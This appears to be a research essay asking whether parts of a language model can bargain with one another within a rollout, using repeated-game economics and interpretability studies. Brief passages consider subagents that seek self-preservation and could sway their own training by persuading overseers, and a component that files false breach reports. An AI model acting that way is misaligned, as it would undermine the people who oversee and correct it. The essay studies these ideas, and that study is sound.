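
A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives the table enough columns for two players with up to 64,000 actions each, so the number of outcomes is not an obstacle for a language model. But the table can still have duplicate rows, and the way a transformer works makes them quite likely.

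Suppose A and B both support the word "Sorry" by adding the same vector to the residual stream. If nothing between them and the output treats their contributions differently, the final stream, and therefore all 128,000 probabilities, will be the same whichever of them doesn't add the vector. Radner's partners have this problem in its purest form, because only the sum of their efforts affects the outcome.

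More often, perhaps, the effects will overlap without being identical. Suppose a breach by A raises the chance of X by 0.16 and of Y by 0.14, and a breach by B does the opposite. The rank is still 3, so the theorem applies. But when A breaks the deal, it now becomes almost as likely to be owed a favour as to owe one. If *T* is the size of the debt, the breach costs A only

0.16*T* − 0.14*T* = 0.02*T*

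*T* must be 15 to outweigh a gain of 0.3. A single unlucky token would then leave a component owing as much as it earns in 15 rounds of cooperation, and only very patient parties could sustain that.

The parts could instead judge each other over many tokens. With the probabilities in the table, if one part offends steadily, the excess of one kind of bad token over the other reaches two standard deviations after about 14 tokens. With the overlapping effects, this takes about 4,000 tokens, which is most of a 5,000-token rollout. The offender can benefit in the meantime. The 4,000-token estimate also assumes that every token is equally informative, which is not true of ordinary text.

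Adding more components makes this harder. If hundreds of them each shift the probabilities slightly, one component's breach is difficult to detect and even harder to attribute. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) gives a result for large groups that is contrary to the optimistic one. Writing the reasoning as a debate between named voices doesn't help much either, since a voice need not correspond to any particular component.

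The internal route could help with attribution. Radner and colleagues note that the loss can nearly disappear if only one of the two parties is hard to observe, and a transformer's visibility rule produces this asymmetry. If A is in a low layer and B is in a higher one, B can in principle read A's past contributions in the cache, while A must rely on the text alone.

In the example with the two-valued token, B could then owe A a favour worth 1 after every bad token. This deters B but gives A a new reason to cause bad tokens, so B has to answer any breach it observes with a penalty of at least 0.6. If both keep the deal, A averages 1.1 per round and B 0.9. Together they get the full 2, compared with 1.8 when neither could observe the other.

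This needs attention heads that detect A's breaches, and no experiment has shown that trained models have them. B would also benefit from reporting false breaches, because they would release it from its obligations. A might be unable to correct these reports, because a component in a standard transformer can't read its own earlier output.

### Later selves and remembered acts

People have a similar problem with themselves. Someone who breaks a diet tonight will remember the dessert tomorrow more reliably than how strong the craving was. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes self-control as a kind of bargaining between a person's successive selves, in which each choice sets a precedent. Giving in today makes later selves more likely to give in, and fear of this gives the person more reason to avoid even a single lapse. Ainslie calls personal rules "promises to cooperate with the individual's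 own subsequent motivational states".

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that supports the idea. Each participant preferred a small sum now to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by another ten days. The researchers then told them that the immediate choice would come up four more times and they could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers suggested that their current choice was the best guide to their later ones, 46% switched, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion had made a difference.

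Bénabou and Tirole explain why a precedent might influence later choices. In their model, a person has either strong or weak willpower and finds out which only when tempted. Later, the person can accurately recall what they did but not what they felt, so they infer their willpower from the act.

For example, suppose a day without any attempt at self-control is worth 1, but seems worth 2 in the morning. Trying and then giving up is worth 1.8. Persevering is worth 4 minus 1 for the effort, but to a weak-willed person the effort feels like 2.5 at the critical moment. Giving up then looks better, by 1.8 to 1.5. But if the person remembers the lapse tomorrow, they will conclude that they are weak-willed and that trying would bring only 1.8. Not trying will seem worth 2, so they won't try, and will end up with 1.

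A person who remembers the lapse thus loses 0.8 tomorrow, which is equivalent to 0.72 today with a discount factor of 0.9. Persevering means losing 0.3 today. A weak-willed person therefore perseveres if the chance of remembering a lapse is at least 0.3/0.72, or about 42%. In this example, they must also start out thinking there is at least a one-in-six chance that they are strong-willed.

The parallel with a language model is closest where later computation has access only to the text. Information about what a high layer did at earlier steps reaches a low layer only through the tokens, much as a person can later judge today's temptation only by whether they ate the dessert. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, a person may wonder whether a lapse came from weakness or from unusual circumstances. A bad token can likewise come from a component or from the random draw, and the text doesn't record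 which. Unlike human memory, the text doesn't fade or become more flattering as long as it stays in the model's input.

Outside control weakens the inference in both cases. A child whose parents enforce good behavior learns nothing from it about their own willpower, and in the willpower model the child is no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to attempt self-control later. If training has pushed a language model to write cooperative-sounding reasoning whatever happens inside it, that reasoning gives later steps little evidence about the parts that produced it.

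The parallel fails for the internal route, because that route gives later steps some access to the earlier state as well as to the act. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", changing the stored activations changed Claude's account of why the word was there, even though the text stayed the same. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this kind of access would remove the incentive for self-control. If people could recall how weak their will had been, a lapse would tell them nothing new, and weak-willed people would have no reputation to protect by resisting temptation.

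In the example of A and B, better access has the opposite effect, because others can see who broke the deal and spare the innocent party. The effect depends on whether the hidden fact is a lasting weakness or an action. A party with a lasting weakness behaves well for fear of exposure only while others are unsure whether it has that weakness, whereas a party tempted to cheat in a particular round behaves better the more clearly others can see what it does.

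Precedents can also work without bargaining. One objection to Ainslie is that a present act can commit a person simply because it predicts what they will do next, even if they have no competing selves. The same applies to a model that reads its earlier reasoning and continues in the same way. Its consistency could come from subagents keeping a bargain, or equally from a single predictor that has learned that texts tend to go on as they began.

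## Are there lasting parties inside a model, and would they trade now for later?

A bargain needs at least two parties, and none of the experiments described so far shows that a language model contains them. To count as a party, a part of the model would have to last through the rollout and have a payoff of its own. It would also need private information, because parts that could see each other's positions could settle their differences at once, without any history.

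### A fixed rule can be a strategy

Having fixed weights during a rollout does not prevent a network from rewarding or punishing others, because a strategy in a repeated game is also a fixed rule, one that assigns an action to every possible history. For example, a player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The rule never changes, but the player treats a cooperative partner differently from a cheat because the partner's past moves are among the rule's inputs.

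Such a rule can consist of just five numbers. The simple players in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) each have a probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. A transformer's weights can encode far more complex rules, if the relevant part of the network can read the history. The important questions are whether training put such a rule in the weights and, if so, whose interests it serves.

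### Heads, circuits and dispositions

An attention head passes the test of identity because it's the same function at every token step. It also has something like private information, since the cache doesn't store its attention weights. But it's hard to find anything that would count as its payoff.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found an unusually well-defined group of heads in Gemma-3-27B. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, five heads copy information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Changing one head at a time had no measurable effect, so if anything were a party, it would be the whole group. But we can predict what these heads do from their inputs, without supposing that they would be better off with one poem than another.

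Learned dispositions are more promising candidates for lasting parties. Some AI safety researchers use the word "shards" for tendencies that a network acquires in training and that become active in certain contexts. A model might have one tendency to please the user and another to correct mistakes. Each would push the text in a recognisable direction, so it makes some sense to say that a reply satisfies one and frustrates the other.

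The weights behind a disposition are there throughout the rollout, but the disposition may be inactive when a concession could be returned. For example, if the tendency to correct mistakes gives way early on and the user makes no further mistakes, there is no later correction for other dispositions to allow in return.

It's also unclear what private information a disposition could have. Its strength might be private, as in Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, where both voters were tempted to exaggerate the strength of their preferences. But if the context directly determines how hard the disposition pushes, it can't exaggerate, and the other parts automatically get an accurate report of its strength. The economic problem arises only if the disposition can push harder than its real stake warrants.

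### Personas

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A character like this comes closer than the other candidates to having aims in the ordinary sense. It has preferences a reader can describe, and it normally lasts for the whole reply.

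It's less clear who the other party would be. *The persona selection model* describes a range of views on what lies behind the Assistant. At one extreme, an "outer agent" uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends. At the other, the network is like a neutral operating system that the Assistant runs on. If there is an outer agent, the model contains two parties with different aims, and one probably knows much that the other doesn't. If the network is neutral, the Assistant has nobody to bargain with unless the model runs other characters alongside it.

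A persona can influence later text through what it writes. In a forum note, Dumas recalls stories that Janus got from base models, which are models without assistant training. In these stories, a character introduces a magic book, declares that its contents will affect the rest of the story, and writes in it. Those words stay in the model's input and do steer what follows. The Assistant could leave commitments for its later self in the same way. But this falls short of a bargain, because novelists also make later chapters fit earlier ones without any agreement among their characters.

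### Voices in written reasoning

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim to have found several parties in one model, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They collected the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and ordinary chat models wrote on 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in each piece of reasoning, such as a question followed by its answer, a change of viewpoint or a clash between viewpoints.

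R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint. QwQ-32B's reasoning was also more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain questions and answers (by 45.9 points), changes of viewpoint (37.8 points) and clashes between viewpoints (29.3 points). These figures compare answers to the same problems and adjust for the reasoning models' longer text.

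Gemini also divided each text into voices and assigned every word to one of them. It found five in R1's work on a chemistry problem, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and an expert who recalled similar reactions. When R1 rewrote a sentence, Gemini found seven, including one that proposed alternatives and another that objected that these added ideas missing from the original. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's attempt.

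Kim and colleagues checked this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check didn't measure how often Gemini would find several voices in the writing of one person thinking aloud.

The causal test used a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1. Kim and colleagues found a feature in it that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They added the feature's vector to the residual stream at every token step while the model attempted 1,024 puzzles, which involve combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all the signs of conversation became more common. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy to 23.8%.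 Randomly chosen conversational features also helped more than randomly chosen non-conversational ones, but only by about 4 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but much weaker evidence that separate voices do. The added vector also made the model check its result about six more times per puzzle and abandon failed approaches more often. A single solver who keeps saying "Oh, wait" and checking again might improve just as much. In a statistical breakdown, such habits account for less than a quarter of the gain, but the rest is only the part that the measured habits don't explain.

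Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Two of them, Evans and Agüera y Arcas, go further in a 2026 essay with Benjamin Bratton, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. It describes a society of thought "debating inside every reasoning model" but adds no new data.

Even if the voices are real in some sense, they have little to trade. They disagree about how to reach the right answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the text as a whole for reaching it. Their statements are also in the text, which is available to every part of the network. To show that voices bargain, researchers would have to find that one of them gets its way more often later because it gave way earlier, rather than because its later arguments were better, and nobody has tested this.

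Here is how the candidates compare:

| Candidate | Is it still there later? | Does it have its own payoff? | Can it hide anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or circuit | yes, as the same function | no sign of one | yes, such as where a head attended |
| Disposition | in the weights, but often inactive | possibly | only if it can exaggerate |
| Persona | usually for the whole reply | probably, as a character | unclear |
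| Voice in the reasoning | it can reappear | no sign of one | not in what it writes |

### Ngo's coalitional agency

Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* explores what an AI system would be like if its goals were full parties. It makes three assumptions:

- Goals behave like subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation, for instance by trying to preserve themselves.
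- The system also has a general goal of making its other goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they develop.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the system's behaviour, but they do affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily they can make binding agreements.

On this view, a simple goal can keep its influence after other goals have become much more sophisticated, because it secured that influence earlier. Ngo compares this to how childhood goals still affect what an adult does.

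Ngo considers objections to all three assumptions. Researchers still argue over whether whole AI systems understand their own situation, so the claim that their subagents do is even more speculative. Ngo finds such understanding plausible for high-level subagents, such as those that correspond to broad worldviews, and less plausible at lower levels. This makes the idea harder to test, because heads and small circuits are the parts researchers can find most easily.

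Goals may also be unable to influence how they develop, because training changes a network's weights whether or not its subagents agree. Ngo replies that AI systems may eventually influence their own training by selecting or creating the data, choosing what to explore or how to think, or persuading the people in charge. But all of these affect later versions of the weights, and within a single rollout a subagent can gain influence only over the rest of the text.

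Ngo also asks what would make an agreement binding without outside enforcement. A later version of the system would often have strong reasons to break promises made by an earlier, less informed version. Ngo tentatively answers that anyone who breaks their past self's commitments has little reason to expect their future self to keep the ones they make now. This resembles Ainslie's account of personal rules, and both work only if the later self can tell that the earlier one broke a promise.

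*Coalitional agency* casts more doubt than Wentworth and Lorell do on the idea that bargaining should turn subagents into a single consistent agent. Suppose two subagents each want as much cake as possible, and they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their shares. Unless the weights are equal, the subagent with the larger weight gets all the cake. The two could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would then want to back out, and might be able to if nothing enforced the agreement.

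### When can all the parts gain?

Ngo later helped formalize part of this picture. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. Subagent *i*'s utility from outcome *o* is log *P*ᵢ(*o*), where *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability it gives to *o*. They chose this measure because training on text rewards a model for giving a high log-probability to the token that came next.

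The subagents then combine their distributions by multiplying them, with weights β that sum to 1:

*P*(*o*) ∝ *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ

Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling. It suits a transformer because the parts of the network add their contributions to a token's score, and adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. A subagent benefits from joining the group if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

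Suppose subagents A and B have equal weight and must choose the first word of a reply. Both favour "Thanks", but A's second choice is "Sorry" and B's is "No":

| Distribution | "Thanks" | "Sorry" | "No" | Expected utility for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| B alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 |

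A is slightly better off in the pool than alone, and B is too, by symmetry. Both are worse off with the simple average, which amounts to letting one of them, chosen at random, decide. Lee and colleagues prove that all members can gain from logarithmic pooling if there are at least three possible outcomes, but never if there are only two. They also prove that averaging can't make some members better off without making others worse off.

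The two-outcome result holds because a subagent gains only if pooling makes its favourite of the two more likely, and the pooled probability always lies between the members' own. So if A and B have different favourites, both lose. If they share a favourite, the one that was more confident of it loses.

Even with three outcomes, some groups can't benefit all their members, whatever the weights. A subagent that gains from joining may also contain smaller subagents that lose.

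I'm not sure these gains are much like gains from trade. In the example, A would get −0.22 if the word were always "Thanks", and A could have made that choice without a partner. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain equals

*H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − *KL*(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ)

where *H* measures how random a distribution is and *KL* measures how far the pooled distribution differs from the member's own. Since *KL* is never negative, members can gain only if the pool is less random than they were. They benefit because the group is more decisive, which is quite different from a buyer and a seller who want different things and find a price that suits both.

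The model also gives subagents no use for a history, because it covers a single token step and pools their true distributions, so no subagent can lie or return a favour. It can't identify the parties either. Lee and colleagues prove that any output distribution can be split into any number of distinct subagents, and they don't claim that these correspond to particular circuits or personas.

One of their theorems shows how easily such components could be mistaken for rivals. If training raises the weight of a friendly persona while leaving the output nearly unchanged, and no other friendly component loses weight, then some component that opposes the persona must gain weight. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone, though an observer might think the opponent had bargained for compensation.

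### The parts may simply be a team

All of this assumes that the parts have different aims, and there is good reason to doubt that, because training adjusts every head and layer to reduce the same loss, a measure of how badly the whole model did. Economists use the word "team" for a group whose members share one payoff but know different things. Team members can misunderstand each other or be unable to share what they know, but they have no reason to lie.

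If the seller and buyer in the original trading example cared only about their combined gain, each would report honestly and they would trade whenever the buyer valued the object more. They would need no history, fees or threats to do this. On this view, the limits on what one layer can read of another's past work make it harder for the parts to coordinate but don't give any part a chance to cheat.

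The usual reply is that selecting a system on its overall score need not make each part aim for that score. A company may survive because it makes a profit, even if its sales staff care only about sales and its safety staff only about preventing accidents, as long as the balance between them is right. Similarly, a network could do well in training with one circuit that pushes towards agreeing with the user and another that pushes towards accuracy. Training would have set the balance between them for familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, both might keep pushing and the result could achieve neither aim.

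The reply shows that separate aims are possible, but there is little evidence that they exist. For example, the "BUT" inside Claude as it argued against its own preference doesn't require a second aim.

Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments are more informative. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on the arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Clashes between viewpoints still became more common, so some kind of conflict can grow under a single shared reward. But changes of viewpoint became less common after about 160 of the 250 training steps, as the model learned to find answers with fewer of them. We would expect much the same pattern from a team that argues only while arguing helps.

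A part of the model would give better evidence of separate aims if it kept pushing the output in one direction even where this lowered the model's score, and found another way to do so when researchers blocked its usual one. A part with only a fixed habit might do the first but would be unlikely to do the second.

### Early token steps that serve later ones

A team can still give something up now for the sake of later, and training on ordinary text encourages this. At each position, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training reduces the sum over all positions. Because later positions attend to earlier ones, what the network computes at position *i* affects the loss at every later position *j*. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position *i*, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position *j*, the gradient that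 training follows is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all *j* ≥ *i*

The terms with *j* = *i* train the network to predict the next token, while those with *j* > *i* train it to compute things that will be useful later, even if they don't help with the next token.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this second kind of teaching matters. They trained some models normally and others "myopically", blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier positions. If the token steps are the parties, myopic training gives each one its own payoff, whereas normal training gives them all a shared payoff.

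The first experiment used an artificial task in which a model sometimes needed the sum of ten values, each calculated from an earlier input. A two-layer network could do this well only by calculating each value as its input arrived. The normally trained models did so even when any given value had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Their error then was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

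The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. The myopic model did better than the normal one at the start of a text, when there was little past to use, then fell behind. A model that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still benefited greatly from them.

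Wu and colleagues conclude that small models leave mostly "breadcrumbs", meaning that a token step computes what it needs for its own prediction and the same information happens to be useful to later steps. Pre-caching, their term for preparation that serves only later steps, plays a smaller part. In a further test, a model that used a normal model's stored states but was not trained to help later positions reached a loss of 3.26. Helping later steps therefore raises a normal model's loss by only about 0.02, a relative drop of about 2% in the correct token's probability. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models got larger.

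Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap with tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training, so the myopic models gave the correct token less than half as much probability. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because this version of myopic training also prevents later losses from training how the network computes its stored keys and values, which the version used by Wu and colleagues allows.

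Rofin and colleagues identify another reason why a token step may compute something it doesn't need. The same weights run at every position, so a calculation that helps at one position tends to appear at others too. Some of what looks like a favour from an early token step to a later one is therefore just a side effect of shared weights.

In Gemma 2, a larger model, the researchers found that the features that helped most to predict several tokens ahead tended to affect later predictions less, relative to their effect on the next-token prediction. They take this as strong support for the breadcrumbs explanation.

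Researchers who study planning look for preparation in trained models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually continued with "an" because it already represented the word "accountant". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Smaller models often wrote "a", but strengthening those features made the right article much more likely.

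This kind of planning reaches only one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the line to lead up to it. Earlier researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did both. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it chose "rabbit" and then wrote a line about hunger that led to that word.

Ma and Rui show how easily researchers can mistake stored information for information that a model uses. In the largest models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models, including Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, switched very rarely, if ever. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

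These studies show early computation helping later computation, but they don't show an exchange. A token step that prepares something for a later step has finished before the later step could do anything for it in return. Only a party present at both steps could give something up at the first and benefit at the second. The myopic experiments also used passages of just 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about trades where the benefit comes thousands of tokens later.

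### Credit for a whole rollout

Reinforcement learning can reward preparation over much longer stretches. In the puzzle experiments by Kim and colleagues, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and the whole rollout then received a single score: 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. In the simplest algorithms of this type, training moves the weights in the direction

(*R* − *b*) × Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ)

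where *R* is the score, *b* is the score that the algorithm expected, and π(*a*ₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at step *t*. If the rollout did better than expected, training makes every token in it more likely, from the first to the last. Kim and colleagues used a more refined algorithm that estimates how promising the text is at each point, so some steps can receive more credit than others. The credit still comes from a reward at the end.

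Under this kind of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. A model that first learned to imitate written dialogues improved faster than one that first imitated monologues. After 40 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues. A version with neither preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

A token written early in the reasoning can thus receive credit for an answer thousands of tokens later. This gives the model as a whole something like patience, but not its individual parts. Every head, disposition and voice that took part receives the same score, so none of them gains anything by holding out for better terms.

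Because this credit is coarse, training strengthens a useless habit whenever it appears in a successful rollout and weakens it whenever it appears in an unsuccessful one. Over many rollouts the two effects tend to cancel, so the coarseness probably doesn't leave much room for parts with aims of their own. A separate aim is more likely to survive if it helped during training, like the sales staff's interest in sales.

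### What training selects and what a rollout can learn

Behaviour that looks like a bargain could arise in two ways. Training over many rollouts might select weights because they make the model behave cooperatively, or a model with fixed weights might work out during one rollout how another party behaves and respond to it. A party learns from the rollout's history only in the second case, but that case usually depends on training of the first kind.

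Weis and colleagues studied both together. They trained small sequence models to play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each match lasted 100 rounds. A model played half its matches against another learning model and half against one of the simple five-number players, chosen at random, without being told which kind of opponent it had.

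A model trained only against the simple players learned to work out an unfamiliar player's rule within a match and settle on the best reply to it. The researchers then froze this model's weights and trained a new model against it. The new model learned to exploit its opponent's adaptation by pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such exploiters played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within matches and then, as training continued, through changes to their weights.

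This shows that fixed weights don't prevent a party from responding to a shared past. But the players were separate networks with separate rewards, and both had full information about the payoffs. The result also depended on training against a variety of opponents. When the researchers trained a model only against one other learning model, both ended up cheating. The same happened when they gave the models their opponents' identities.

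The parts of a language model, by contrast, always train alongside the same other parts and share one loss. Training has therefore put little pressure on them to learn to identify an unfamiliar partner, let alone to exploit one or reciprocate its help.

Whole language models have some of these skills. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which models and classic strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models' input included the earlier moves. Their wins and their lead in points both grew with the number of rounds. This fits learning during play, but a small, steady advantage would also build up a lead. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), the models' written reasoning about the same game mentions reciprocity and tit for tat by name.

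Language models probably learned ideas such as reciprocity from human writing, where people discuss them often. A model that understands reciprocity could presumably write two voices into its own reasoning and have them trade favours. The text would give the voices a history of a sort, but they would still share a single reward, and the model could drop either of them at any time.

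## Does one rollout contain enough rounds, and what does its ending do?

Whether a rollout is long enough depends less on the number of tokens than on how often the parties' private values change. In the economic models, a round of bargaining is an occasion on which the parties settle something, and their values may have changed since the last one. A rollout of 5,000 tokens contains fewer than 5,000 such rounds. For example, a model that has decided to refuse a request may need 200 tokens to word the refusal, and the parties' values may stay the same throughout.

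### Values that last

Skrzypacz and Toikka prove that persistent values make efficient trade harder, as long as a high value now makes high values later more likely. In one of their examples, each party keeps its value at each step with a fixed probability, here called *g*, and otherwise draws a new one.

Let the buyer's values and the seller's costs again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer who starts at 0 gains nothing until she draws a new value. After *t* steps, the chance that she is still waiting is *g*ᵗ. If she isn't, she expects the usual gain of 1/6 per step. With a discount factor of δ, her estimate of the average gain is

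(1 − δ) × Σ δᵗ (1 − *g*ᵗ)/6 = 1/6 × δ(1 − *g*)/(1 − δ*g*)

A seller who starts with a cost of 1 has the same estimate. Efficient trade is possible if the two estimates add up to at least 1/6, which gives

δ ≥ 1/(2 − *g*)

The theorem also covers runs of fixed length. Skrzypacz and Toikka don't work out that case for this example, but it is a short calculation from their condition. If the parties trade for *N* steps and weigh all of them equally, efficiency requires

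*N* ≥ 2(1 − *g*ᴺ)/(1 − *g*)

| Chance of keeping a value (*g*) | Average life of a value | Discount factor needed if trade has no end | Steps needed without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.909 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.990 | 160 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.999 | 1,595 |
| 1 | for ever | none is enough | none is enough |

For long-lived values, the last column is about 1.6 average lifetimes. The two right-hand columns apply only if a banker covers temporary losses or the parties can't back out after joining.

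Frequent changes in one party's value can make up for infrequent changes in the other's. At a discount factor of 0.99, two similar parties must each draw a new value every 99 steps on average. If the buyer's value changes at every step, the seller's can last 9,801 steps.

### Fixed aims and changing needs

If a subagent's private value is just the strength of a disposition fixed in the weights, then *g* is 1 and no rollout is long enough. But its value may also depend on what the task requires. For a tendency to correct mistakes, the value is high when the text contains a mistake and low otherwise. That value might change every few hundred tokens in a debugging session, but hardly change in a conversation about a single sensitive topic.

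The part of the value that changes is probably the less private part, which is a problem for bargaining. Mistakes are in the text, which every component can read. The strength of the tendency, which stays fixed, is more likely to be hidden.

Patience can sometimes overcome a fixed secret. In an earlier example from Skrzypacz and Toikka, the traders privately knew whether their own values tended to be high or low, and no amount of patience was enough. A buyer's values could average as little as 1/3 over the long run. If the worst-placed buyer's values instead average about 0.42, and the worst-placed seller's costs about 0.58, a discount factor of 2/3 is enough. The harm therefore depends on how wide a range of strengths the other parties must allow for. Parts that trained together may have adapted to each other's usual strength, which would narrow the range.

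Uncertainty about persistence is a greater obstacle to efficient trade. Skrzypacz and Toikka give an example in which each party privately knows how persistent its own values are. Efficient trade is possible in this example only if it would be possible when everyone's values were as persistent as they could possibly be. A small chance that one party is permanently stuck in the worst position can rule out full efficiency, even if that party is not actually stuck.

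Some kinds of dependence between rounds help. Suppose there are two rounds and the values reverse, so that a buyer at 0.2 in the first round is at 0.8 in the second. The worst-placed buyer is then at 0.5 and expects to gain 1/8 per round. Adding the worst-placed seller's 1/8 gives 1/4, well above the required 1/6. With unrelated values, two rounds are barely enough. A rollout that alternates between drafting and checking might resemble the reversing case, since a subagent that loses out during drafting can expect to do better during checking.

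### Why smaller steps don't help much

Parties might get more rounds by dividing the same rollout into smaller steps. Skrzypacz and Toikka distinguish this from patience, because meeting more often brings the next round closer but also leaves the parties' values less time to change in between.

In the limit of very short rounds, their condition for full efficiency is that new values must arrive at least as fast as the parties discount the future. Suppose a value lasts 1,000 tokens on average. If a gain 500 tokens away counts only about 37% as much as one now, full efficiency is impossible whether a round is a paragraph, a sentence or a token. If a gain is discounted that much only when it is 2,000 tokens away, full efficiency becomes possible once the rounds are short enough. Shorter rounds always make the condition a little easier to meet, but they can't make full efficiency possible when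 new values arrive more slowly than the parties discount the future.

Whether a rollout of fixed length is long enough depends on its length relative to the average life of a value. If a need changes every 100 tokens, a 5,000-token rollout is 50 lifetimes long. If the need changes every 5,000 tokens, the rollout is only one lifetime long, less than the 1.6 required.

Even these figures hold only if there is a limit to how badly off a party can be. If values follow a bell curve, which has no lowest point, a party might start very low and take almost any length of time to recover. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that fully efficient trade then needs a subsidy as large as the whole expected gain, however patient the parties are. This result concerns full efficiency and doesn't rule out achieving most of the gains.

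### How many decisions a quota needs

Quotas work without money, but they need enough decisions for a party's real needs to be close to its quota. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) calculate how many in *Quota Mechanisms*. For example, if a doctor must prescribe each of three medicines to a set share of 200 patients, on average at most 10% of the patients will get the wrong one. This assumes that the patients' needs are independent and that each medicine's quota matches the share of the population that needs it.

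For any particular set of cases, their bound for a single party is

share of wrong decisions ≤ (*m* − 1) × *d*

where *m* is the number of possible needs and *d* is the share of cases by which the real needs differ from the quota. The factor *m* − 1 allows for chains of lies. Suppose four cases call for A, A, B and C, but the quota demands one each of A, B, C and D. The party could report A, D, B and C, which misstates one case. It might prefer to report A, B, C and D, which misstates three. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no scheme without payments can guarantee a smaller factor in general.

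Chance differences between needs and quota shrink with the square root of the number of decisions. Lowering the bound from 10% to 5% therefore takes about 800 decisions, and lowering it to 1% takes 20,000. The bounds for different parties add, so two parties with three possible needs each could produce errors in up to 20% of 200 decisions.

Results can be much better than this worst case for particular problems. In *A note on linked bargaining*, Cohn (2010) designed quotas specifically for a buyer and a seller. The quotas were skewed away from the expected mix of values, and Cohn found that the losses shrink exponentially with the number of trades.

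If a need lasts about 100 tokens, 200 roughly independent decisions take 20,000 tokens. A 5,000-token rollout contains only about 50 such decisions, for which the one-party bound is 20%. Quotas are also no longer the best scheme when needs persist. Ball and Kattwinkel describe a scheme by Escobar and Toikka that instead tests whether a party's whole sequence of claims would be plausible from an honest party. To run this test, a referee would have to remember the order of the claims as well as their number, and know precisely how needs tend to change.

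A longer rollout doesn't correct a wrong quota. If the quota for one of three medicines is one percentage point too low, the doctor may get nearly 2% of cases wrong, even with very many patients. Training would have set any quotas in a network to suit typical tasks. On an unusual task where one need is ten percentage points more common than usual, up to 20% of decisions could be wrong under the same bound.

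### The last round

Every rollout ends, and a known ending causes a problem however many rounds come before it. Skrzypacz and Toikka show that if trade has a fixed last round, no arrangement can be efficient, honest, voluntary and free of outside money in every round.
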